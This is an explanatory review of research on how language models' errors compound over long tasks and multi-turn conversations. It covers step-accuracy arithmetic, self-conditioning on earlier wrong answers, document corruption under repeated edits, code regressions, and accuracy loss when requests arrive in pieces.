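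Every question in a group had the same right answer, so accuracy partly reflected a model's tendency to answer yes or no. That may be why GPT-4 did much worse than chance. The recognition rates cover only false claims, so a model that answered no to everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10 per cent or less on primes and 30 per cent or less on flights. Snowballing still occurred in about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, because a mistake could now appear in the working. GPT-3.5 once wrote that three flights left a city that had only two, then listed a third that did not exist. Models in a reasoning mode now write out such steps by default, so they rarely commit to an answer in the first word, but a wrong intermediate step can still lead to further errors.

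### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of t correct steps in a row is p^t. To find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success falls to s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step reaches a 50 per cent chance of failure after 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it takes 693 steps.

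| Accuracy at each step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

If each token has a probability e of taking a language model's answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. This formula supports both pessimism and optimism about language models. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, used it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that a model writes each token based on the ones before it). According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the verdict in September 2025.

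Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests of single questions can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent barely raises the score on such a test, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

LeCun's version holds only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that these assumptions describe the systems people use. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the formula gives an even chance of failure after about 70 tokens. Models now write correct programs thousands of tokens long, so either their error rate is very small or they can recover from many errors.

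Miranda's alternative gives the model a chance of getting back on course. Let e be the probability of going wrong at a step and r the probability of recovering at a step once it has gone wrong. Over a long task, the share of steps at which the model is on course settles at

r / (r + e)

With invented values of 1 per cent for e and 20 per cent for r, the model is on course about 95 per cent of the time, however long the task, whereas the simple formula gives 37 per cent after 100 steps. This kind of recovery could come from a program that tests each step and sends failures back, or from a model that rereads its working and notices a slip. The simple formula is a better guide when nobody checks and every mistake stays in the finished product. For example, a wrong figure in a report stays wrong even if the next 50 pages are good.

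### Separating length from a model's own mistakes

To find out whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task so easy that nearly every model could do one step of it. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the user gives one word, and the model looks up its value, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total.

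Suppose the running total is 25 and the next word is worth 40. The model should reply 65. If it replies 63 and the next word is worth 10, a reply of 73 is the wrong total, but the researchers count that step as correct because the model added 10 correctly. This scoring separates new mistakes from old ones that the model carries forward.

Qwen3-32B, the best of seven open models in the first experiment, got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The models' step accuracy fell as the conversation went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent would have produced the same result. The models could look up values or add numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these, so they struggled mainly with doing both while keeping track of the total.

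Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer, which an earlier section covers, or because it contained wrong totals. The researchers separated these causes by writing the model's earlier replies themselves. They made every previous total correct in some histories and a chosen share wrong in others. If length were the only cause, accuracy at turn 100 would be the same for every history.

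Both causes mattered. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier total was correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a list full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same tendency is useful when a user provides correct examples to imitate.

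Three larger models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were correct. They still got worse as the researchers added errors to those answers.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show self-conditioning. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Developers also train such models by rewarding correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

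The other remedies the researchers tried had mixed results:

- **Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn** helped Gemma models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.
- **Majority voting** among several answers at each turn helped only slightly, although it had worked well for GPT-3.5 on school maths.
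- **Keeping only the most recent turns** clearly helped, because it removed old mistakes from view. A running sum suits this method, since the last total contains everything the model needs. In the Lisbon conversation it would have deleted the remark about stairs.

A running sum is much simpler than the work people give to agents, so Sinha and colleagues also searched other researchers' annotated records of failed agent runs for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its own mistakes. They found a similar pattern in roughly 20 per cent of failures on general research tasks, 33 per cent in simulated online shopping and 48 per cent in simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the cases by hand, and it is often hard to decide which step was wrong. The pattern is common outside the laboratory task, but the figures don't measure how many of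 those failures it caused.

### When a wrong value stays in the conversation

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) looked more closely at values a model has to carry from one reply to the next. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records in a row. For each one, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers, copy a code, and indicate whether that code had appeared before. Its replies stayed in the conversation.

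In 20 runs the model wrote 8,000 counts without an error. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and about 63 per cent of the lines had a wrong number. The same happened in all 20 runs on a second computer. The model's work on the current record changed much less, if at all. The count also went wrong in every run when Serval added a shorter block listing the codes already seen, which was meant to help the model spot repeats. Context added to help with one part of a task can therefore cause errors in another.

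In another experiment, Serval secretly raised one count by 10 at about the hundredth record and changed nothing else. The model did not correct the count in any of the 20 runs. It kept adding one to the wrong number, so each step was correct by Sinha and colleagues' scoring, but every later count was 10 too high. This is the same kind of error as the Lisbon one, and it can happen without any rise in the rate of new mistakes.

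When a short message before each record gave the last correct count, the model returned to the right value within one or two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder also prevented errors caused by the irrelevant text: the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it.

This kind of reminder works like a slot in a scripted assistant, but in these experiments the software already had the right count. Serval's results also come from one small model without reasoning. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that a reasoning model might have recounted the records and corrected the error on its own.

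### Twenty edits to the same document

When people use a model to work on a file, errors can remain in the file after the conversation ends. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 kinds of work, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music. The test uses real documents from the internet, mostly a few thousand tokens long.

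Every editing task in the test comes with an instruction that reverses it. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for each edit. Ten round trips make 20 edits.

A separate program for each kind of work compares the restored document with the original. The recipe program bases 40 per cent of the score on ingredients, 40 per cent on steps and 20 per cent on tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

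After 20 edits, the average score across 19 models was about 50 per cent. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 75 per cent, which Laban and colleagues describe as corrupting 25 per cent of the content. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 per cent, the researchers' standard for reliable work, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

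Each edit took place in a fresh session containing the current files, some related but unnecessary documents and one instruction. The model never saw its earlier replies, so errors could pass from one edit to the next only through the files, where nothing marked which parts were wrong. The original version was also gone, so a model that suspected a mistake had nothing to check it against. In a single long chat, the original might still have been in the transcript.

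### How the losses compare with constant compounding

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 per cent after one round trip and 80.9 per cent after ten. If every round trip had reduced the score by the same proportion, the score after ten would have been 0.968^10, or 72 per cent.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Score after 10 if losses were constant | Observed score after 10 | Runs with at least one large loss |
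|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | less than 0.1% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The predictions are only an illustration, because a similarity score is not a probability. All 19 models finished above the score predicted from constant losses, though by very different amounts. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have been a poor guide to which one to trust with a long job.

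The formula suits the last column better because that column shows probabilities, namely the share of runs in which a single round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened in 6.5 per cent of runs on the first round trip. At a constant rate, it would have happened at least once by the tenth round trip in 1 − 0.935^10, or 49 per cent, of runs. The observed figure was 38.1 per cent, so large losses also became rarer than constant compounding predicts.

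This does not mean that the models recovered. Some documents are probably much harder to edit than others, so models would fail on the harder ones early, leaving the easier ones to continue. Most documents also had fewer than ten edits, so the test repeated them, and a model would often face an edit it had already completed safely.

Large losses account for about 80 per cent of all the damage. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents never suffered a large loss, while others lost a great deal at once, so the score of 80.9 per cent does not mean that every document lost a fifth of its content. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest altered it, which is harder to notice.

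### What makes the damage worse

Scores fell more on longer documents, and the difference grew with each edit. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 per cent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 per cent on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unnecessary documents raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8 per cent, though the gain after two edits was only 0.4 points. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 per cent and was still declining, though more slowly.

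Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average and 3 for GPT-5.4, even though targeted edits should protect the rest of a document. The models often rewrote the whole file instead of using code to change part of it, and the tools added more text for them to read. GPT-5.4 used code for 45 per cent of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10 per cent, so newer models may benefit more. The researchers describe their tools as basic, and the result is weak evidence about how specialised editing products perform.

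The 25 per cent figure does not predict what an ordinary user would experience. Few people reorganise a document and reverse the change ten times, and the hardest edits in the test restructured a whole document, such as by splitting or merging. Nobody looked at the file between edits in the test. However, the test's instructions were complete and clear, while real requests are often vague, which Laban and colleagues expect to increase the damage.

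The test also did not include the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. Scores had risen from 14.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 71.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later in March 2026. Current models would probably do better, but the gap between 80.9 and 98 per cent was large enough that it may not have closed.

### Edits to charts

A mistake in a chart's code can also stop the chart from appearing. In *ChartEditBench*, Kapadnis, Baghel and colleagues (2026) had models make five successive changes to a chart's code, each time starting from their own previous version. If the code no longer produced a chart, the software went back to the last version that did.

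Scores still fell at every turn. Between the first and fifth changes, the overall score fell by 20 per cent for the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 33 per cent for InternVL3-1B, a very small model. Going back to the last working version could not prevent this, because code can run without errors and still draw the wrong chart.

Kapadnis and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating errors, but they also made the later requests harder. The first might ask for new colours and the fifth for a different type of chart, so part of the decline would have occurred even if each change had started from a perfect chart. The models followed the last instructions about as well as the first, while the chart as a whole looked less and less like the correct one. This is more direct evidence of accumulation, although harder changes might also explain some of the difference, since they alter more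 of the picture.

Requests that changed the data were harder than those that changed the style. No model did well at adding a rolling average, which replaces each value with the average of several neighbouring ones. Models often started or ended the calculation one position too early or too late, or applied it to the wrong data. The resulting line can look plausible, so a user who checks only the chart's appearance could easily miss the error.

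### Code that stops working as requirements grow

In programming, a "regression" is a change that breaks something that used to work. Ma, Huang and colleagues tested six models on 542 short Python tasks in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (July 2026). The first turn asked for a function, and seven more asked the model to extend it, for example by rejecting invalid input, storing earlier results for reuse or keeping a log. The researchers reran the original tests after every turn. None of the later requests cancelled the first, so the program should have kept passing.

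Between 40 and 73 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, passed fewer tests at the end than at the beginning. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2 to 72.4 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.1 to 31.6. For five of the six models, the biggest drop came on the second or third turn, when the user asked for input checks or support for more input types.

The researchers examined 384 failures by hand and attributed 21.1 per cent to the loss of an earlier requirement or of details in the code. In 55.7 per cent of the failures, new code conflicted with existing code, most commonly because a new check rejected valid input. Suppose a function correctly accepts an empty list, and the user asks it to reject bad input. If the model treats an empty list as bad, it breaks the function while appearing to do what the user asked, and this can happen even when every earlier message is still in its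 context.

DELEGATE-52 found Python the safest of its 52 fields. A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' results. DELEGATE-52 had models rearrange existing code and restore it, with no new requirements, whereas each turn in Ma and colleagues' test adds a requirement that can interfere with the others. Ma and colleagues also used mostly older or smaller models, so their failure rates are probably higher than a programmer would see with a leading model today.

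Some of the lost behaviour also returned, so errors are not always permanent. Qwen3-32B's pass rate fell from 72.7 per cent on the first turn to 49.5 on the third, then rose to 66.5 on the sixth. The model wrote out the whole program at every turn, so it had repeated chances to repair it. However, no model's final pass rate was as high as its first, and the one model specialised for reasoning ended below Qwen3-32B. Reasoning may stop a model from imitating its past mistakes without ensuring that it notices when two requirements conflict.

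### Tests, rollback and other checks

Ma and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models. The first repeated all the earlier requirements before each new request. The second ran the original tests after every turn. If the pass rate had dropped, the software showed the model its last version that had passed and had it try once more from there.

| Model and remedy | Tests passed, first turn | Tests passed, eighth turn | Points lost |
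|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no remedy | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, requirements repeated | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, tests and rollback | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no remedy | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, requirements repeated | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tests and rollback | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 |

Repeating the requirements hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's losses over the conversation, which fits the finding that conflicts caused more failures than forgetting did. The model's final score was more than 4 points higher, but most of that difference was already present on the first turn, before the remedy began, because its answers vary from run to run. Tests and rollback cut DeepSeek-V3's losses by almost three quarters and Llama-3.1-8B's by about a third. Using both remedies together was no better than tests and rollback alone.

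The experiment gave rollback an advantage because the researchers used the same tests to trigger the retry and to calculate the final score. The software could therefore detect every failure that counted, whereas a programmer's own tests are seldom that complete.

Many other kinds of document have no tests. Version control, which saves each version of a file, lets people undo a bad edit, but only after someone has noticed it. Comparing each new version with the last should help most where damage comes in large, rare losses, as in DELEGATE-52. It works less well when an edit is meant to rearrange the whole document, since almost every line then differs.

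Errors are also easier to find early. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes an experiment with four agents that worked in sequence on financial analyses. The researchers inserted 346 errors at the first stage. As the work passed from one agent to the next, a false figure became part of a calculation, then of a sentence, and finally of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage and 50.9 per cent at the last, and 23.7 per cent reached the final output undetected.

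Using another model as the checker can make results worse. In tests on spreadsheet tasks, *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) had a separate decision-making model, Jev, judge whether the main model's work was finished. This check raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0 to 66.4 per cent but lowered the rate for a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 87.9 to 81.1 per cent. Four other models also did worse with the check.

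By the previous section's formula, revision produced a net gain for GPT-5.4 mini only if the share of bad results repaired was more than 1.5 times the share of good results spoiled. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it had to be more than seven times. In one of GPT-5.4 mini's tasks, Jev rejected a cell that contained a formula instead of the required value, and the model then fixed it. In one of GPT-6.1 Sol's tasks, Jev objected to cells that the model had correctly left blank.

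## The loss of accuracy when instructions arrive piece by piece

In the programming tests just described, the first message was a complete request and the later ones extended it. People often start with an incomplete request. Someone might ask a chatbot to find a hotel, then mention the budget, the dates and the stairs one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks both in a single message and spread over several. The models scored 39 per cent lower on average when the details came gradually.

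According to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026), the paper first appeared in May 2025 and won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Philippe Laban also led the FlipFlop and DELEGATE-52 experiments covered in earlier sections. Other researchers have since reproduced the drop but disagree about whether it comes from the model's own earlier replies or from ambiguity in what the user writes.

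### Turning one request into a conversation

Laban and colleagues took complete requests from existing tests and split each into pieces, which they call shards. A language model cut the request into single facts and reworded each one as something a person might type. The first piece always states the goal, such as "write a Python function", and the others can follow in any order. To check that nothing had been lost, the researchers ran each request ten times in its original form, ten times as a list of its pieces, and ten more times with the list shuffled. They dropped a request if either list scored below 80 per cent of the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining request by hand.

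This gave 90 to 120 requests for each of six tasks:

- writing Python functions
- writing database queries
- sending commands to other software, such as a music player
- solving school maths problems
- writing captions for tables
- summarising about 20 documents

The first four are marked right or wrong, and the last two on a scale from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o-mini played the user in most conversations. It had access to the complete request and chose which piece to reveal next, at most one per message, so it could answer a question from the model under test. It was prompted to be lazy and brief and not to ask questions. The model under test was not told that more details would follow. It could attempt an answer at every turn, and only its best attempt counted, which gave it an advantage over a model that had to answer a complete request once. The researchers checked several hundred conversations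 and found simulation errors that hurt the model in fewer than 2 per cent.

In the most important control, models received all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. They achieved 95.1 per cent of their score on the original requests, so rewording explains little of the drop. Long contexts do not explain it either, because most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens.

### A house sale in five messages

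In one of the maths problems, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 per cent. The task is to calculate his profit. The increase is 150 per cent of the purchase price, or $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000. Josh spent $130,000 in total, which leaves a profit of $70,000.

In the sharded version, the user first writes that a friend has sold his home and asks how much profit the friend made. The next three messages give the purchase price, the repair bill and the rise in value. In the fifth message, the user says that this is everything they know and asks for the profit again.

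The following example, with invented figures, shows how a model could go wrong by answering too early. After the second message, it assumes a sale price of $120,000 and gives the profit as $40,000. When the user mentions the repairs, it subtracts $50,000 and reports a loss of $10,000. When the user says the value rose by 150 per cent, it applies the rise to its assumed sale price, which gives a new price of $300,000 and a profit of $170,000. Each update follows from the one before, but they all depend on a sale price the user never gave.

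Llama-3.1-8B made this kind of mistake in a conversation that Laban and colleagues published. The user asked for the total calories in Andrew's pastries, without saying what they were. The model made up four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a "Hazelnut Tiramisu Pastry Strip", and estimated the calories in each. Over the next five messages, the user explained that Andrew had baked 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, and gave the figures needed to calculate their calories. The model added these to its invented list as types E and F. It correctly calculated 40,000 calories for the rolls and 45,000 for the muffins, but gave 45,000 as its final answer instead of 85,000, apparently because it was no longer answering the original question.

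### How the 39 per cent drop relates to 25 points

In their introduction, Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90 to 65 per cent, or 25 points. That is a relative loss of only 28 per cent, which seems to contradict the 39 per cent figure. Averaging their published scores across the models explains most of the discrepancy.

| Task | Complete request | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|
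| Python functions | 72 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 36 |
| Software commands | 90 | 51 |
| School maths | 87 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries | 22 | 14 |
| Average of the six tasks | 66 | 39 |

The average gap is about 26 points, or about 40 per cent of the average score of 66 on complete requests. The published figure is 39 per cent because the researchers divided the sharded score by the complete-request score for each model and task, and these ratios average 61 per cent. The introduction's gap of 25 points is about right, but its scores of 90 and 65 are too high. Even the four right-or-wrong tasks average only 84 and 49.

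The same model could lose much more accuracy on one task than on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on Python functions but from 95.4 to 33.3 on software commands.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A model can lose accuracy because some tasks become too hard for it or because its results become less consistent. To distinguish these, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. If the scores for one request are S₁ to S_N, its average performance P, aptitude A and unreliability U are

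P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose two models each attempt ten requests ten times and both average 60 per cent. The first always solves six requests and never solves the other four, so its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The second solves each of nine requests in six or seven of the ten runs and never solves the tenth request, so its average aptitude and unreliability are both 90. A user can learn which tasks to give the first model, whereas the second might succeed or fail at almost any task, though trying again often helps.

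The models behaved more like the second case. When requests arrived in pieces, average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, and unreliability rose from about 24 to 50. A typical near-worst score (aptitude minus unreliability) therefore fell from about 53 to 15. The strongest models were the most consistent on complete requests, but in conversation they were about as unreliable as the weakest.

Removing randomness from the model's choice of words did not solve this. When GPT-4o always picked the most likely token, its unreliability on complete requests fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversations it was still 29.7, even when the simulated user had the same setting. Computers round some calculations slightly differently from run to run, which can change a word in an early reply and so alter the rest of the conversation.

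Splitting a request across just two messages made GPT-4o much less reliable. Researchers tested 31 complex requests, dividing each into different numbers of pieces, from one to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability score was 19 with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight.

Some tasks do not lose accuracy when instructions arrive piece by piece. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German text about as well when users supplied it two sentences at a time as when they supplied it all at once. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing what is already there, whereas every new fact in the house problem changes the answer.

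### Newer models and users who change their minds

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with newer models, and the loss shrank from 39 to 33 per cent. Results on the Python task improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent. The overall improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because their baselines appear to differ. The Decoder describes the new loss as the gap between sending the pieces gradually and sending them in a single list, whereas the original 39 per cent was measured against the complete request. Measured against the list, the original loss would have been about 36 per cent.

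Real users also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026). They took problems with known answers and invented earlier messages that would lead up to each one. A user might begin with a related question, give a wrong detail and correct it, or leave out a detail until later. By the final message, the user wanted exactly what the original problem asked for, so the researchers could mark the reply against the original answer.

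In the main test, each conversation contained two new details, two corrections and two changes of task. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent. The table shows the separate effect of each kind of change.

| Changes during the conversation | School maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete request) | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
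| Two details added | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details corrected | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two changes of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

In maths, adding or correcting details did little harm, but changing the task lowered scores by 11.5 points. The pattern was reversed in document search. The samples were small, with 100 search questions and 50 software repair tasks, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Some other models scored zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues found that agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files, so those scores partly reflect the limit.

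The loss came from the added changes rather than the number of turns. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 per cent on maths with one change of each kind over four turns. Its score was 87.5 per cent when three extra turns repeated earlier messages, but fell to 82.0 per cent when those turns made three more changes.

### The case against the model's own replies

Laban and colleagues attributed much of the original drop to models answering too early and then relying on those answers. In the maths and Python conversations, models that first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the final fifth. This does not prove that early answers cause failure, because harder problems may also invite earlier guesses. But the length of the finished programs also supports the explanation. Correct programs from gradual conversations were 27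 per cent longer than those from complete requests, probably because they still contained parts of earlier guesses.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (February 2026). In 103 of Laban's sharded maths problems, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a placeholder and kept all the user's messages. Accuracy partly recovered. In one problem that a model now solved, it had previously invented a detail early on and carried it through to its answer. In another, faulty working had led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

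Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors or habits that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. In one real conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for simplifying data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it did not work. Without the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found pollution in 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies across 150 real conversations. In the most common form, GPT-5.2 kept the content or style of an earlier reply despite a new instruction.

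Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the polluted replies. The pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is weaker evidence against length as the cause than it appears, because a reply cannot carry over code from an earlier answer that is no longer there. Some cases might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history, but the researchers do not report that comparison.

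Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (March 2026) that models stick to their earlier reasoning whether it is right or wrong. They had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the reply before it. The two were usually very similar, and about equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. This result resembles the earlier experiment in which models were less likely to change an answer when they could see that it was their own.

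Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to identify the cause of each wrong final answer. It attributed between 70 and 90 per cent of them to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The researchers included only problems that the model solved more than 70 per cent of the time when it had all the information at once. This suits a study of what a conversation adds, but it leaves out many problems that the model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-4o's judgement about a cause is weaker evidence than removing the suspected cause, as Huang and colleagues did.

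### The case against ambiguous messages

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the main problem is working out what the user wants. They consider an early guess a reasonable response to an incomplete request, because developers train models to be helpful and users dislike repeated questions. Errors arise when the user's next message is ambiguous and the model chooses the wrong meaning.

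They split the model's task into two parts. If C is the conversation so far and I is something the user might want, then

P(reply | C) = Σ P(reply | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum covers every possible I. The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly defined task, and the second is its ability to identify the task. Suppose a model does clearly defined tasks correctly 95 per cent of the time but identifies the right one only 60 per cent of the time. If a misunderstood task never produces the right answer, its success rate is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent.

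Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone. If a user has left something out, they argue, a larger model can only make a better guess about what an average user would want. As evidence, they point out that weak and strong models in Laban's data lost about the same share of their performance. Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5. But Liu and colleagues give the loss as about 60 per cent. That figure matches the share of performance the models kept, and the actual loss was 39 per cent.

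Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. A separate assistant then answers the rewritten request. To teach the mediator, the researchers took five examples from each task in which a model had failed in conversation but succeeded with the complete request. Another model compared the two versions and wrote general rules for rewriting. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the mediator raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6 per cent, compared with about 91 for complete requests. (The paper prints 92.7, which does not match its scores for the four tasks.)

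A memory system that stored facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 per cent to only 56.5, whereas the mediator raised it to 73.9. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that forgetting details was not the main problem.

### Testing the two explanations against each other

The claim about missing information does not fit Laban's test. The model lacks details it needs in the early turns, but it has all of them by the last turn. When the same details arrived as a list in one message, models performed almost as well as on the original request. The mediator's success also counts against the claim, because the mediator reads the same conversation and adds only general rules about rewriting. One rule it learned, which is close to Huang and colleagues' remedy, was to collect facts only from the user's messages, "ignoring AI responses".

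Liu and colleagues make a stronger point about how a model interprets a user who does not object. Laban's simulated user rarely corrected a wrong assumption. If the model guesses a sale price and the user replies only "He spent $50k on repairs", the model might take this as acceptance of the guess. The same sentence would be clear in a list, so the ambiguity may come partly from the model's own reply. This could help explain why adding details lowered GPT 5.5's maths score by only 3 points in the later test. The simulated users in that test introduced new details with phrases such as "I forgot to mention", which signal that the earlier answer needs to be reconsidered. The newer model and the fact that users added details only twice may also have contributed to the smaller drop.

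Another of Laban's experiments allows a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributes. After an ordinary conversation in which the details arrived gradually, the user told the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, listed every detail again and asked for another attempt. The model no longer had to piece the request together, but its old replies were still in the conversation. The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

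| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual conversation | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Gradual conversation followed by a recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All details in one list, no earlier replies | 90.9 | 84.4 |

For both models, the recap closed about half of the gap between the gradual conversation and the list. The other half remained even though the model had just received the whole request, which suggests that the old conversation was still interfering. The estimate is rough because the recap also gave the model an extra attempt and indicated that its earlier answer was wrong. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with either explanation alone.

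Tack and colleagues' results also support a mixed explanation, in which misunderstanding the request accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. They asked GPT 5.1 to state, at the end of each turn, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98 per cent of the time after two new details and 96 per cent after two corrections, but only 82 per cent after two changes of task. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 exactly what the user wanted at every turn, its accuracy on database queries after two changes of task rose from 65 to 75 per cent, still short of the 80 per cent it reached on complete requests.

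Training can help. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems revealed piece by piece until it scored as well on them as on complete ones. The effect of model size is harder to judge. GPT-5.2 lost almost half of its performance in Liu and colleagues' tests, a larger share than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini lost, so greater ability does not guarantee a smaller drop. However, GPT-5.4 and its mini version coped about equally well with changing requests on maths, while the smallest version, nano, lost considerably more, even though all three had scored almost the same on complete problems. Extra capacity may help only up to a point.

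### Why reasoning modes did not help

Reasoning did not help models when instructions arrived piece by piece, even though the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested did not make more mistakes when their earlier answers were wrong. In Laban's test, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64.1 and 60.8 per cent of their performance, close to the average for all models. In Tack and colleagues' test, switching reasoning on changed GPT 5.1's accuracy from 83 to 82 per cent on maths and from 64 to 66 per cent on database queries.

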